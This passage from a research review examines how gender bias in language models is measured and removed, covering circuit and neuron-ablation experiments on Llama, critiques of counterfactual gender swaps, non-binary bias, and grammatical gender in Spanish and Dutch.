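They first looked for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task by itself. To find one, they compared the model's internal signals on a prompt and on an altered version of it. They scored each connection by multiplying the change in its signal by an estimate of how strongly that signal affects the answer, then kept the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

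The circuits for facts and stereotypes overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for giving the gender of people described by a stereotype, such as nurses, did as well as the full model at giving gender from a pronoun. Circuits found with names transferred least well to other tasks, which fits the evidence from BERT that models partly separate names from gendered words. But transfer may also depend on how varied the prompts used to find a circuit were, as Veloso and Schütze suggest for gendered nouns.

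They then tested whether removing the stereotypes would damage the facts. They identified the 50 neurons that contributed most when Llama predicted gender from a stereotype, and set their output to zero. The table shows the average probability of each kind of answer:

| Prompt and answer | Before | 50 neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped prompt, expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Stereotyped prompt, opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
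| Stereotyped prompt, neutral answer | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual prompt, correct gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Factual prompt, opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Factual prompt, neutral answer | 1.3% | 7.8% |

Testing only the stereotyped prompts would make the change look more successful than it was. The expected gender became 21 percentage points less likely on those prompts, but the wrong gender became nearly twice as likely on the factual prompts. The model preferred the wrong gender for 5.5% of the factual prompts, up from none.

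The results look less favourable still when the two genders are compared directly. On stereotyped prompts, the expected gender was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before the change and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. By this measure, the change weakened the facts more than the stereotypes. Most of the apparent improvement came from neutral answers such as "they" and "person", which are good answers when the prompt is about a nurse.

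Veloso and Schütze changed neurons rather than training text, so their results don't show that data edits do the same damage. The risk should depend on the edit. Swapping every gendered word turns "The mother said she was tired" into "The father said he was tired", which preserves the facts. Swapping only the pronouns gives "The mother said he was tired", which teaches the model something false. The pretraining studies by Biderman and colleagues and by Nadkarni and colleagues both changed pronouns but left nouns like "mother" alone, so pronoun-only edits particularly need testing with factual prompts.

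Names are hard to place in either category. *GKnow* treats the link between "Mary" and "she" as factual, though it acknowledges that guessing gender from a name can be wrong. Weakening that link could make a model better or worse, depending on its use. A translator may need the link to choose a pronoun, but an employer has no good reason to use it when comparing candidates.

Some links between stereotyped words also have little to do with gender. "Engineer" and "car" may both be closer to "he" than to "she", but they would appear together even if nobody associated either with men, because engineers design cars. If an edit makes the two words less similar, the model may have lost knowledge about engineering.

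It would be useful to compare the pair "engineer" and "car" with "engineer" and "football", which have little in common besides an association with men. An edit that removes gender bias and little else should weaken the link with "football" more than the link with "car".

### Does changing "she" to "he" isolate gender?

Better tests could solve these measurement problems, but not the problem that *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises. Counterfactual methods treat sex as a trait that is separate from its social effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, nobody can change sex while holding those effects fixed.

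One example comes from a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and arrows from both to admission. To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher holds the department fixed and changes only the applicant's sex.

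This calculation assumes modularity, which means changing one arrow leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that society's view of maths as a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society. In a world without that view, "male" and "female" would have different meanings, and might also have different effects on admission.

Their analogy is with religion. Believing that the Pope is infallible, attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are what make Catholicism the religion it is. A diagram could show being Catholic as the cause of these beliefs and practices, but if all of them changed, there would be no separate "being Catholic" left to cause anything.

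The argument also applies to edited sentences. Suppose an edit changes only the pronouns in "Amy is a nurse and her patients trust her" to give "Amy is a nurse and his patients trust him." If working in a job associated with women means something different for a man, the two sentences describe situations that differ in more than gender. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that such comparisons may require an incoherent theory of social categories such as race.

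These experiments change text rather than people, so if changing "she" to "he" alters a model's output, that effect is real regardless of what gender is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that someone could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. They object to treating the result as the effect of Catholicism alone. Similarly, an experiment can support the claim that pronouns near "nurse" raise a bias score, but not the broader claim that it has isolated the effect of gender. The comparison between names and gendered words needs only the narrower claim.

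The objection has more force when an experimenter must decide which words to edit. If a CV changes from "she" to "he", the experimenter must also decide whether to change a period of maternity leave or a place in a women's rugby team. Keeping these details makes the CV unusual for a man, but changing them gives him a different history. The amount of bias that remains after someone removes the "gender cues" from a biography therefore depends on which details they count as cues, and no experiment can settle which ones they should count.

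Unlike changing one test sentence, swapping every pronoun in the training text changes the model's associations with "he", so a score that uses "he" to represent men no longer measures the same thing. Testing with unedited words such as "father" would help, though their associations may have shifted too.

### Beyond two genders and English

A list of pairs such as "he" and "she" omits people who are neither men nor women. Swapping the words in each pair leaves "they" unchanged, and many bias scores also exclude it. If a model gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.495 each and "they" 0.01, a score that compares only "he" and "she" will show no bias.

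Havinga's study shows that a test comparing only women and men can miss bias involving non-binary people. It gave the decision models yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and changed only the stated gender. Five of the six models were significantly more likely to give the favourable answer for women than for men. The same five also favoured non-binary people over men, by about as much or more, so women weren't necessarily the group treated most favourably. The effects were small, at most 1.5 percentage points for women and 2.2 for non-binary people.

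Many name lists come from American records, so they apply less widely than they seem to. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this problem in a Spanish translation of WEAT that had kept the name "Amy". The name exists in Spanish but is uncommon and has upper-class connotations that were not intended in the English test.

Another flaw in the translation was that nearly all its nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture). Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the scores partly reflected grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

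Grammatical gender also makes it hard to edit pronouns alone. In Spanish, "the tired nurse" is "la enfermera cansada" for a woman and "el enfermero cansado" for a man, so all three words change. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, and "está cansada" ("she is tired") shows gender only in the adjective. An experiment on gendered words in Spanish would have to edit articles, nouns and adjectives together. A Spanish version of WinoBias would not work, because the form of the noun would often show which person the pronoun refers to.

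Dutch marks gender less than Spanish does, but the study by Nastas still had the problem. Software grouped the names, nouns and pronouns that referred to the same character in 619 children's stories, then swapped the gender of about half the groups. It did not adjust the articles, so "de jongen" ("the boy") became "de meisje" instead of "het meisje".

The test also had to use gendered nouns. It divided the probability of the more likely word by that of the less likely one, so a score of 1 meant no bias. For a sentence about carpenters building a house, the original model scored 303 in favour of "timmermannen" over the feminine "timmervrouwen". Much of that score may reflect how rare the feminine word is in Dutch. Dividing it by the same ratio in a neutral sentence, as with "someone" in English, would help separate the word's rarity from gender bias about carpenters.

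The fairest test of the swaps compares the model trained on swapped stories with the one trained on unedited stories. The swapped-story model was less biased on 45 of the 100 test sentences and the unedited-story model on 55, a difference that chance could easily explain.
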